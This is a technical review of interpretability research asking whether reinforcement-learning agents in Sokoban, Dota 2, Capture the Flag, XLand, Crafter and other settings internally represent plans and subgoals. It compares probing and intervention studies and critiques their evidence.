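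A probe that passes all these controls still shows only that the information is present. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which a property had the same value in every training example, so it was useless for the model's task. Probes could still learn to read the property from the model.

The remedy is to intervene. Bush and colleagues used the simplest method, which adds the probe's own weights to the activations:

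$$g' = g + w_k$$

Adding the "chest next" weights, (−1, 1), turns (2, 1) into (1, 2). The scores are now 0 for the key and 1 for the chest, so the probe gives the chest a probability of 73%. Arithmetic guarantees this change in the probe's output, so the real test is whether the agent now goes to the chest.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, add only as much as it takes to raise the score to a chosen level α. For activations $h$ and probe weights $p$,

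$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

If α is 3, the chest's score has to rise by 4, so the formula adds 2 × (−1, 1) and gives (0, 3). When a probe has several possible answers, the method also sets the competing scores to zero. If α is too low, the change may have no effect, and if it is too high, the agent can move at random.

Interventions also need controls. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires that an edit differ in its effects from no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target, and that it leave unrelated information alone. In the maze, a "blue key" edit should send the agent to the blue key without affecting its ability to walk around walls. Bush and colleagues compared their edits with random vectors of similar length. In one test, the random vectors produced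 the intended behaviour about a third of the time, compared with 95% for the trained probe. Without that comparison, a 40% success rate might have been mistaken for evidence of a subgoal representation.

Another method, *activation patching*, copies activations from one run into another. It doesn't depend on a probe, but it transfers everything the copied activations contain. If a researcher copies the agent's entire hidden state from an episode in which the blue key was next, the agent may head for the blue key because it now has the maze from that episode in memory.

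A large patch that fails can be more informative than one that succeeds. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) probed language models for the animal they were about to introduce into a story. The probes worked well in some models, but replacing all the activations at the probed token with those from another story produced the other story's animal less than 10% of the time. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguish a *planning-compatible representation*, which a probe can read, from a *causally active planning site*, where patching redirects the output. In their tests on rhyming couplets, several models had a planning-compatible representation at the end of the first line, but only one had a causally active planning site there.

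Removals that have little effect are harder to interpret. Belinkov reports that removing a property that probes detect well doesn't always hurt the model much. When it doesn't, that suggests the model wasn't using the property, but the model may have a backup. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found 122 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that carried a coding model's next subtask. Blocking those heads from reading the task hardly affected the model, but blocking a broader set of 250 damaged it badly.

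### A move, a path or a subgoal

An agent on its way to the key could represent its next move ("left"), its path ("left, left, up, up") or its subgoal ("the key"). These usually go together, so evidence for one easily passes for evidence for another. A researcher can separate them by changing the maze while the agent is walking:

| Change to the maze | Next move | Path | Subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
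| A wall appears further along the route | same | different | same |
| The key moves to the other side of the agent | different | different | same |
| The chest opens by itself, and the key lies on the way to it | same | same | different |

A pattern for "fetch the key" should survive the new wall and the moved key, and should switch off when the chest opens. (If the network encodes the subgoal as a particular square, moving the key will change the pattern too. In that case, the pattern should at least be the same for all routes to that square.)

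The same goes for interventions. An edit that makes the agent step left may have changed only the next move. If the edit sends the agent to the key from any square, around walls added after the researcher trained the probe, it has changed something more like a subgoal.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's actions up to 10 steps ahead, and these did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw input. The agent apparently didn't store a list of upcoming moves. It did represent, for each square, the direction in which it would next push a box off that square, and together these directions trace a path. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained probes to identify the next box and the next target, which are closer to subgoals. These probes partly succeeded, but edits based on the probes barely changed what the agent did.

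Sen Sharma and colleagues have a good test for distinguishing a subgoal from the particular steps used to reach it. They took activations from a model that was about to write, for example, a palindrome check in C++, and inserted them while it was writing Python. The model usually went on to write the same check in Python, with different code, so the activations specified what to do but not the exact steps. However, the prompt had listed the subtasks, so the model didn't have to come up with them.

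### Definitions of planning

Researchers also disagree about what counts as planning, and their definitions affect what they report. Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. They say an agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

Taufeeque and colleagues separate having a plan from searching for one. Their plan is simply the sequence of future actions $a_k$. A network *causally represents* it if a simple model $m$ can predict those actions from the network's current activations $z_t$ and a hypothetical future state $s_k$,

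$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$$

and if editing $z_t$ changes the actions as $m$ predicts. The requirement about editing is essential. An agent that follows a fixed 50-row table would pass the prediction requirement, because $m$ could copy the table and read each move off the future state. It would fail the other one, since nothing in its current activations affects its later moves. *Search*, on their definition, also requires generating several complete or partial plans and picking the one with the best predicted outcome.

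Hanna and Ameisen count a language model as doing *latent planning* only if its representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write a context that fits the word (backward planning). A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" plans if its representation of "accountant" makes it choose "an" over "a". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", but this isn't backward planning, because it would write "is" next whatever the capital was. Their definition also excludes a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though a probe could predict its output far in advance.

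Backward planning resembles fetching a key to open a chest, because the later goal produces the earlier step. But the definition of backward planning doesn't require the model to represent the earlier step in advance as something to achieve. The two definitions from Sokoban don't require this either, since a plan made only of individual moves could satisfy them.

Sen Sharma and colleagues come closest to defining a subgoal. They look for a state that forms before the action begins, that the model can carry out in different ways, and that lasts while it does so. Their definition doesn't require the model to compare alternatives, so an agent could meet it with a fixed rule that activates a "key next" state whenever the agent faces a locked chest and has no key. That agent would have a subgoal, but it would not have a plan by the standard of Bush and colleagues.

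## Do agents trained on long tasks hold their next objectives in memory?

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight for about 45 minutes, until one team destroys the Ancient, a structure in the other's base. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in April 2019, chose about 20,000 actions per game. It often gathered several heroes to attack a tower. Destroying the tower may have been a subgoal, but *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) raises the possibility that the agent just does as much damage as it can in the next few seconds and towers fall as a result. If the agent plans its attacks, its memory might contain the plan before an attack begins.

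### Predicting which tower falls next

Each hero had its own copy of the same network, whose memory was a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. Raiman and colleagues reasoned that little besides the hidden state could keep a hero's actions consistent over long stretches of a game, so it should contain information about plans. They trained small multilayer networks, called decoders, to predict future events from the hidden state. These events included the hero helping to destroy a particular enemy building, the enemy destroying one of the team's buildings, and the hero reaching a particular part of the map. Other decoders predicted rewards from kills and penalties from deaths.

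Labelling the data was difficult because OpenAI trained the agent on slices of 34 seconds, and a tower might fall a minute after a slice began. Raiman and colleagues solved this in the way that a value function does, by letting later predictions serve as labels for earlier ones. If $x_t$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, the label at step $t$ is

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\ x_t)$$

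Here γ is 1 − 1/900, and there are 7.5 steps per second. If a tower will fall in 60 seconds, the label is γ⁴⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The slice ends 26 seconds before the tower falls, so an accurate decoder outputs about 0.81 there. Discounting that output back over the slice's 34 seconds gives 0.61 again, even though the tower falls after the slice ends. However, an output of 0.61 is ambiguous, because it could mean that the tower will certainly fall in a minute or that it has a 61% chance of falling right now.

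Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 games that the agent played against itself, after using 4,000 other games to choose the threshold above which an output counted as a prediction. They repeated this for versions of the agent from different points in training. Predictions of the team's own attacks improved little after version 10,000, while predictions of the enemy's attacks kept improving until the end of training, at version 56,000. With later versions, the decoders could also predict correctly further ahead. Raiman and colleagues concluded that the agent planned its objectives 30 to 90 seconds in advance.

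They also followed the predictions during the two games against the world champions. In the first game, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team carried it out. By the time of that attack, the decoders were also predicting attacks on towers inside the enemy base, which followed 29 seconds later. In the second game, the decoders predicted that an attack would continue to a tower on the left side of the enemy base. They stopped predicting this when an enemy hero came to defend the tower.

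Berner and colleagues describe a similar case. As two heroes attacked a tower, the decoders predicted with increasing probability that they would help destroy it. Human players chased the heroes away, and the probability fell to zero. Half a minute later, the small computer-controlled soldiers that accompany each team destroyed the tower anyway. So the predictions depended on something about these heroes and not just on the condition of the tower.

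It isn't clear that the decoders were reading an intention. They also predicted the loss of the team's own buildings, which can't have been a subgoal, and sometimes the death of a hero that was running away and in fact escaped. An agent trained to estimate future reward needs to anticipate both good and bad events. A forecast that the team will attack a tower might help it estimate the value of a position even if the forecast plays no part in sending the heroes there. Like a plan, the forecast would also weaken when defenders arrived.

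Raiman and colleagues didn't intervene on the hidden state, for example by changing the prediction from one tower to another and watching where the heroes went. They also report no comparison with decoders trained on the raw game data. The agent received about 16,000 numbers at every step, including the position and health of the visible units, and a decoder might be able to predict many attacks a minute ahead from these alone. Decoders with several layers can also compute part of the prediction themselves. However, the predictions about buildings didn't influence the agent's training, so OpenAI didn't teach the network to store them.

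### Rewards for towers

OpenAI did, however, reward the agent for destroying those same buildings. Berner and colleagues list every reward:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25, 3 or 4.5, depending on the tower |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 |
| Damaging the Ancient | 5 × share of its health |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a hero | 5 |
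| Unlocking the strongest soldiers | 4 |
| Gaining or losing health | 2 × a measure of the change |
| Gaining or losing mana, which powers spells | 0.75 × share of the maximum |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit |
| Spending gold without using the courier | 0.0006 per unit |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point |
| Landing the final blow on an enemy soldier | −0.16 |
| Denying the enemy a final blow | 0.15 |
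| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Losing the courier, which delivers items | −2 |
| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second |

(The negative rewards for kills and final blows offset part of the gold and experience that come with them.)

The agents received two thirds of the reward for destroying a building gradually, as it lost health, and the rest when it fell. OpenAI also subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward. All rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40% every ten minutes of the game, so a barracks destroyed after 30 minutes was worth about 1.3 instead of 6.

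The reward was heavily shaped. Berner and colleagues based it loosely on the potential-based bonuses of Ng, Harada and Russell, but the guarantee that such bonuses leave the best policy unchanged doesn't apply to it. As with a bonus for picking up the key, the decoders can't show whether the agent worked out the value of towers for itself. The agent did give substantial weight to distant rewards. With its discount factor of 1 − 1/6300, a reward 14 minutes away counted for 37% of its full value.

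Berner and colleagues also trained a smaller agent whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost. It reached a rating of 155 on a scale where random play scores 0, a hand-written program about 105, and the version that beat the world champions 254. It consistently beat the hand-written program, though it learned far more slowly than an agent with the shaped reward. It played the early game poorly but learned to coordinate fights late in the game. This network would be ideal for testing whether agents represent towers as subgoals, since its reward did not include them. Neither study reports decoding this agent's hidden state.

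### When winning selects the rewards

A compromise is to reward intermediate events but let the final outcome determine how much each one is worth. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) did this for Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. A player scores a capture by touching the flag in the opponents' base and carrying it back to its own base while its own flag is there. The opponents' flag is thus much like the key in the grid, and the player's own base is like the chest. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

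The agent learned nothing when it was rewarded only for winning. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each of 30 agents its own table of rewards for 13 events that earn points in the game, such as capturing a flag. They trained each agent on its table with reinforcement learning. At intervals, losing agents copied the networks and tables of better agents, with occasional random changes of 20% up or down, so tables that led to more wins spread through the population.

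The rewards changed considerably over 450,000 games. Early on, picking up the enemy flag earned a large reward. Later, that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent (which sends it back to its base) and the penalty for letting the opponents capture a flag both doubled. Agents defended their home base more often as that penalty grew. Selection for winning set the size of each reward, but the designers chose the 13 events that could be rewarded. The agents also trained on two auxiliary tasks, predicting rewards and controlling what appeared on the screen.

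Jaderberg and colleagues trained linear probes on the agents' hidden state to answer 40 yes-or-no questions about the game. The questions were asked about the distant past, the recent past, the present and the future, which gave 200 features. One feature was whether the agent had the flag. Another was whether it would soon be in the opponents' base, which is close to a question about its next objective.

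The agents represented the past particularly well. A probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91%, compared with 70% for a simpler agent trained by playing against itself (chance is 50%). Single units also came to represent some facts. After 45,000 games, information about whether the agent's teammate held the flag was spread over many units. By about 200,000 games, a single unit carried this information and was active only when the teammate held the flag.

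Most of this is evidence that the agents kept a good record of the game, not that they held objectives. Some agents' behaviour is more suggestive. They learned to wait in the opponents' base for a flag to reappear, which makes little sense unless the flag's return matters to what they do. Only agents with a two-speed memory did this. One part of their hidden state changed at every step, and another changed more slowly. Jaderberg and colleagues had included the slower part to encourage memory and consistent sequences of actions. They didn't alter the activations to test whether any of the features they decoded controlled where an agent went.

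### Goals supplied as an input

The agents in Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, played in XLand, a large family of simulated 3D worlds. Each agent received its goal as part of its input, and the goal was different in every task. A goal consisted of alternatives, each made up of one or more relations between objects, players and floors. For example, an agent might have to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent.

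In each 900-step episode, the agent received a reward of 1 at every step where the goal was satisfied and 0 otherwise. It received nothing for partial progress, such as satisfying one of two required relations. In this respect the reward is close to outcome-only, although an agent could collect it long before the end of an episode. To encourage exploration, the first few generations of agents had a different reward, which they received for repeatedly satisfying a goal and then undoing it. Each later generation learned partly by imitating the best agent from the previous generation.

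The designers built in much of the subgoal structure. An auxiliary task trained the network to predict which relations in its goal were currently true. The network also contained a module that separately estimated the value of pursuing each alternative and passed on the hidden state for the one with the highest estimate. It would therefore be unsurprising to find that the network represented parts of its goal.

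Stooke and colleagues recorded activations from 30,000 episodes. They fitted a two-dimensional grid of reference points to the activations without using labels, and assigned each activation to the nearest point. They then labeled a point "holding an object", for instance, if most of its activations came from moments when the agent was holding an object. They considered a property represented if these labels were right at least 80% of the time, averaging the accuracy when the property was true and the accuracy when it was false.

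By this test, the agent represented whether its goal was currently satisfied, even though its input didn't include the reward. It also represented whether one relation or several still had to change before it would receive a reward, a rough measure of how much work remained. But the state of all the relations in the goal, including those in alternatives it might not be pursuing, failed the test in every part of the network that Stooke and colleagues examined. They suggest that the agent attended mainly to the alternative it was following.

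One would expect a subgoal representation to be selective in this way, because a general description of the world would cover both alternatives. However, the only evidence is that the neglected alternatives could not be decoded. Points fitted without labels can miss information that a linear probe would find, and getting every relation right is harder than getting a few right. The auxiliary task had also trained the network to predict the relations in its goal, so either the network had learned this poorly for the neglected alternatives or the test missed what it had learned.

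In another experiment, Stooke and colleagues changed the goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. On 500 simple tasks, the agent then did almost as well as an agent that started fresh with the new goal. Evidently, its memory of the old goal didn't keep it from switching to the new one. However, the experiment intervened on the agent's input, not on any activations that might represent a subgoal.

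An agent can achieve a useful intermediate result without having planned it. In one episode, an agent had to reach a purple pyramid on a higher floor and threw objects about, as it tended to do when it had no solution. A slab happened to land against the upper floor, and the agent used a gadget to freeze it in place, forming a ramp. Shortly afterwards, with the pyramid and the ramp both in view, the agent's value estimate rose sharply, and it walked up. The timing of the rise suggests that the agent identified the solution only once the ramp existed, though an observer who saw only the result might think it had built the ramp to reach the pyramid. The agent's decision to freeze the slab is harder to explain if it had not yet identified the solution.

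### The next achievement and the next position

Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, sets out its objectives more explicitly, as 22 achievements, many of which depend on others. To make a wooden pickaxe, for example, the agent has to collect wood, place a table and stand near it. Moon, Yeom and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, trained agents by giving them a reward of 1 the first time they unlocked each achievement in an episode, so the reward covered intermediate achievements as well as final ones. The agents didn't receive a list of achievements or their prerequisites, so they had to discover the order.

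One study trained an agent with PPO, a standard policy gradient method, using an ordinary network that took the current image as input. It then froze the network and trained a linear classifier to predict the next achievement from the network's activations. The classifier was right 44.9% of the time. Guessing evenly among the 22 achievements would be right 4.5% of the time, although always naming the most common one would do better. The classifier's confidence was usually low, and the median probability it gave to the correct achievement was only 0.24.

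The episodes came from an expert policy, so the labels recorded what the *expert* unlocked next. The classifier could succeed if the activations contained enough information about the situation to predict what a skilled player would do. If an image shows wood in the inventory and no table nearby, placing a table is a reasonable guess whether or not the network represents it as an objective. A classifier trained on the agent's own episodes, compared with a baseline trained on the raw images, would have been better evidence.

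Moon and colleagues took the low confidence as a sign that the agent might struggle to choose actions directed at a particular achievement. They added a training phase that pushed the activations for each state and action closer to those for the next achievement, and further from those for other moments in the episode. The phase also matched up similar achievements in different episodes. Together with a memory of the previous achievement, the method produced agents that unlocked all 22 achievements within a million steps of training. The improvement suggests that information about the next achievement is useful, but the method changed too much at once to show how the network used that information. The improvement also shows that reward alone hadn't produced a strong representation of the next achievement, even though the agent was rewarded for every achievement.

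In ForageWorld, agents have to survive instead of completing a list. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, placed them in a 96 × 96 grid with cows, lakes and predators, of which the agent could see only a 9 × 11 area around it. At every step, the reward depended on four quantities, health, food, drink and energy:

$$R = 0.1\,\bigl(1 + \textstyle\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(q_i - 5)\bigr)$$

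Here $q_i$ is the level of each quantity, and 5 is about half the maximum. The reward is 0.5 when all four are above 5 and 0.3 when one falls below. The agent gets no separate reward for finding a cow or returning to a lake. But it receives a reward at every step, which is far from rewarding only the final outcome, and eating can raise that reward immediately.

The agents first explored in widening loops, then returned by direct routes to places where they had found food. Simmons-Edler and colleagues analyzed which patch of food an agent would choose, starting 50 steps before it ate. Agents preferred patches where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators, and patches they had visited recently.

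Simmons-Edler and colleagues looked for the destination in the network by training linear decoders on its 512-unit hidden state. The decoders could predict the agent's position better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps ahead, and could recover its past positions about as far back. The agents ate about once every 95 steps, so the longest predictions covered roughly the time between meals. The decoders worked only for position relative to the agent's starting point, not relative to the agent itself.

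These agents, however, were also trained to report their position relative to where they had started. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed this task, the decoders did no better than chance and the agents performed worse in large arenas. The reward alone therefore didn't produce the representation of position that the study found, despite the study's claim that planning-like behaviour emerged without any special machinery. Agents without the task may still have represented destinations in some other form, such as "the patch with the most cows", which a decoder for coordinates would miss.

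Even with the additional task, an agent's future position isn't necessarily its destination. An agent can't get very far in 50 steps, and these agents often returned to their starting point. A decoder that had learned these tendencies could use the current position to predict the future one fairly well without finding any plan. A better test would compare moments when agents stood in the same place but later went to different patches.

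### One goal and no reward

The strictest case among these systems has no reward at all. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave a simulated robot arm one observation of the state it should reach, such as a block lying in the left-hand bin. The other tasks were putting a lid on a box, putting a peg in a hole and moving through a spiral maze. Random actions never succeeded at any of the arm's tasks in 600,000 episodes.

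The training signal was the order in which states occurred. The network turns a state $s$ and an action $a$ into one list of numbers, φ(s, a), and a possible future state $s_f$ into another, ψ(s_f). Combining the two lists in the way that a linear probe does gives a score. Training raises the score for a state that really came later in the episode, compared with states taken from elsewhere. For $N$ candidates, of which the first is the real one, it increases

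$$\log \frac{e^{\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(s_f^{(1)})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(s_f^{(j)})}}$$

For example, if the real future state scores 2 and two others score 0, the fraction is 0.79. After enough training, the score measures how much more likely than usual the agent is to reach a state after taking a given action. The policy learns to choose actions with high scores for its goal.

Unlike GRPO, this method can learn even when every attempt fails. An attempt that knocks the block into a corner still provides information about how to get it there. The agent always tried to reach the one difficult goal when it collected data, but its policy also trained on other states it had visited as if they were goals. The algorithm therefore supplied many intermediate goals without the designer choosing any. When Liu and colleagues restricted the policy's training to the difficult goal, performance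 fell.

The agent learned skills in a consistent order on the arm's three tasks. It learned to move its hand to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and then to pick it up and direct it. On the bin task, it had learned all of these skills before it first got the block to the goal. The agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts with the lid, 9,329 with the block and 15,895 with the peg.

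Each skill makes the next one possible, so the order resembles a sequence of subgoals. But the order could also arise because an agent can't learn to lift an object before it can reach one. The agent also did things with no obvious use, such as flipping the lid over and pushing the block far away. Later in training, it could bend down and grasp the peg again after dropping it. This is better evidence that its behaviour was organized around having the peg in hand, though a policy that responds only to the current state could also recover the peg.

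Extra guidance from the designers didn't help. Agents that practised on easy and difficult goals chosen by people did worse on all four tasks. A method with a separate part for proposing subgoals succeeded only in the maze, and a standard method rarely reached the goal even with a shaped reward. Liu and colleagues don't have a theory of why their method explores so well. Keeping φ and ψ as separate lists seems to matter, because performance dropped sharply when a single network computed the score from the state, action and goal together.

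Liu and colleagues examined the network before its first success on the bin task. They placed the hand and the block together at many locations and measured the size of ψ at each one. It was larger at the walls and floor of the bins, which neither the hand nor the block can pass through. The network had therefore learned something about the layout of its surroundings before it could do the task, but this doesn't indicate what the agent is about to do. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the activations encode "grasp the block" while the hand is still on its way, or whether changing them would send the hand somewhere else.

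## What does a network that plays Sokoban represent of its plan?

Researchers have tested one kind of agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, much more thoroughly than the agents in Dota 2 or Capture the Flag. They have changed its route by altering its activations, and they have traced much of the arithmetic that produces the route. There is little doubt that the agent's network represents a plan, but it is less clear that the plan contains subgoals.

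### The puzzle, the network and the reward

A Sokoban level is a grid with walls, boxes and targets, and the aim is to get every box onto a target. The levels in these studies have an 8 × 8 playing area with four boxes and four targets. The agent moves one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it. It can't pull a box, push two at once or push one into a wall. A box in a corner can't be moved again, so one push can make a level unsolvable.

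Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network in 2019 under the name Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It is a recurrent network whose hidden state has the same layout as the board. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square. The values of any one of these numbers across all the squares form a map of the board called a *channel*. A layer computes a square's new numbers mainly from the old ones on that square and its eight neighbours, using tables of weights, called *kernels*, that are the same for every square. The layers also receive the current view of the board and a summary of the whole hidden state. All three layers run three times before each move. The network has no built-in simulator of the game or procedure for searching through moves.

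Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on 250 million moves, after which it solved 97.3% of new levels. Taufeeque and colleagues trained another on 2 billion moves, and it solved 99.3%. The second network's rewards were:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step | −0.1 |
| Pushing a box onto a target | +1 |
| Pushing a box off a target | −1 |
| Finishing the level | +10 |

An agent that finishes in 30 steps and never pushes a box off a target receives a total reward of 10 + 4 − 3 = 11. Bush and colleagues list the same rewards, except that the penalty for each step is 0.01.

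The obvious subgoal in Sokoban is to get one particular box onto a target, and the network receives a reward of +1 for doing so. Early in a long level, the next +1 can outweigh the final reward of 10, because both groups set the discount factor γ to 0.97. The final reward then counts for about 4 when it is 30 moves away and for less than 0.5 when it is 100 moves away. The +1, and the −1 for pushing a box off a target, resemble the potential-based bonuses of Ng, Harada and Russell, with the number of boxes on targets as the potential, but they would match exactly only if γ were 1.

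The reward is therefore shaped, which limits what we can learn from the network. If it represents "this box goes on that target", the designers' bonus may have trained it to. But the bonus is the same for every box and target, and it doesn't depend on the route or the order. The network also gets no bonus for moving a box out of the way, which many levels require. So the bonus can't directly produce representations of routes or of clearing a path.

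### Arrows on the board

Bush and colleagues guessed that a network with this layout would plan square by square. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers come from what the agent did in the rest of the episode.

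The right answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could be very accurate by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines how many of a probe's "up" predictions are correct with how many of the true "up" squares it finds. A perfect score is 1. For the middle layer, the scores for the four directions fell in these ranges:

| What the probe sees | Box pushes, activations | Box pushes, raw board | Agent's steps, activations | Agent's steps, raw board |
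|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square | 0.91–0.93 | 0–0.31 | 0.82–0.83 | 0–0.23 |
| 3 × 3 patch | 0.93–0.94 | 0.40–0.42 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.33–0.35 |

The one-square baseline is weak, but even the 3 × 3 baseline scored less than half as well as the probes on the activations. Enlarging the patch barely improved those probes, which suggests that the network stores the information they predict about a square at that square's position.

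When the answers are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues give examples of these routes changing before the agent has done anything irreversible. In one level, a box's route first goes down a short corridor, where the box would have blocked the agent's way to another box and target. A few rounds of computation later, the route goes the long way round. In other levels, two boxes first have routes to the same target, and then one box's route changes to lead to a different target.

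Changing the board gives a better idea of what the arrows depend on. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a box's route, the arrows formed a new route to the same target. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows switched to it in some levels but not in others. When the board had no agent, arrows still joined boxes to targets, although in some of these levels they faded after many steps. The arrows therefore can't have been just a forecast of the agent's next few moves.

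These examples come from levels that the researchers designed for the purpose, so they don't show how often such changes happen. Bush and colleagues also ran a numerical test in which they forced the agent to stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes. This gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, and the arrows predicted the agent's later behaviour more accurately as the rounds went on.

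The extra time also changed what the agent did. In one set of levels, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns +1 immediately but seals the corridor, so the agent has to push that box aside first. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels with no extra time. To solve at least half, it needed two steps of waiting when the corridor was 10 squares long and three when it was 14. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the agent's planned path grows backwards from the far end during the wait. Once the path reaches the mouth, the planned push of the near box changes direction.

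### Changing the route

Bush and colleagues then added the probes' weights to the activations. They used 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and another 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short route or a long one. Left alone, the agent took the short one every time. The edit marked the squares of the short route as "never" and put an arrow on the first square of the long one. It counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The controls used random vectors of similar length:

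| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe | Agent's path, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edit put only one arrow on the long route, so the network must have supplied the rest. But the "never" marks also contributed a good deal, since success rates fell without them, especially for the agent's own path. Marking squares this way is a bit like closing a road so that drivers take a detour. Both routes led to the same place, so this experiment changed the path but not any subgoal.

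An experiment with corridors came closer to showing a subgoal. The agent failed all 200 levels in the set unless it had time to wait. When Bush and colleagues added a single arrow at the corridor's mouth, representing the agent stepping in, the agent solved levels that it would otherwise have failed. The arrow represented a later step, but adding it changed the agent's first push, which now moved the box aside. The agent gets no reward for that push. This is good evidence that a later step in the plan can determine an earlier one.

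The results also differed by layer. The corridor arrow worked well in layer 2. An arrow on the near box, pointing out of the way, did no better than a random vector in layer 2 but worked much better than the corridor arrow in layer 3. Bush and colleagues suggest that, in layer 2 or just after it, the network checks for conflicts between its planned paths.

They also tracked the arrows through training, using copies of the network saved every million moves up to 50 million. The copies with the clearest arrows also solved the most additional levels when they had five steps to wait. This correlation alone proves little, because almost everything about a network improves early in training. The copies that solved more levels after waiting were also those whose arrows improved during the wait, which is more specific and somewhat better evidence.

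### Walking in circles

The agent sometimes takes extra time even when nobody makes it wait. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) noticed that it would occasionally walk in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward by 0.1. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began in the first five steps.

Several tests suggest that the cycles give the network time to compute. When the agent had to stand still for six steps before it could move, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then followed the same course for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The F1 score of the box arrows (on a scale of 100) rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 at comparable moments in other episodes. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained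 new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. These agents stood still more often, but the total number of steps they spent in cycles, counting steps spent standing still, hardly changed.

Walking in a circle is useful to the agent but the reward penalises it, so training can have reinforced it only through its effect on later rewards. But a probe for whether the agent was currently in a cycle had an F1 score of only 31, compared with 13 for answering "yes" every time. The agent may not represent that it is stalling. It could produce the same behaviour by following a simple rule, such as pushing a box only when the arrow on it is strong enough and otherwise continuing to move. A behaviour can therefore help the agent earn later rewards without clear evidence that the network represents it as a step to take.

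### The next box and the next target

So far, the evidence is about routes. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for subgoals more directly by training probes to find the box that the agent would move next and the target that it would fill next. They used difficult levels from a standard collection and edited the activations to see whether the agent's actions changed to match:

| What the probe predicts | F1 (out of 100) | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
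|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next box push, by square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next step, by square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best case is a lenient measure because, for boxes, the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any one worked without getting the box stuck.

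The box arrows scored well on both measures. The probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, though it had to predict only the direction of the push from a given square, not its timing. Which box the agent would push next was moderately easy to read from the activations, but changing that representation almost never changed what the agent did.

The simplest explanation is that the network stores its plan as a set of paths and has no separate list of subgoals. If every box has a route to a target, and the agent has a path to one of the boxes, a probe can decode the next box from those paths. The network doesn't need to store the next box separately, so an edit based on the probe would have no separate representation to change.

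The edits may also have failed for technical reasons. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations only at the current square of the box, target or agent, which left information on other squares that contradicted the change. When they stopped editing, the network usually went back to a better plan. A probe's weights can also include channels that are only correlated with the answer. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) edited individual channels instead and raised the best-case score for the agent's steps from 20.7% to 53.2%. So the network was using information about the agent's steps more than the earlier edits had suggested, and the same could be true of information about the next box. However, the researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and list no group that represents the next box, though they couldn't interpret 21 of the channels.

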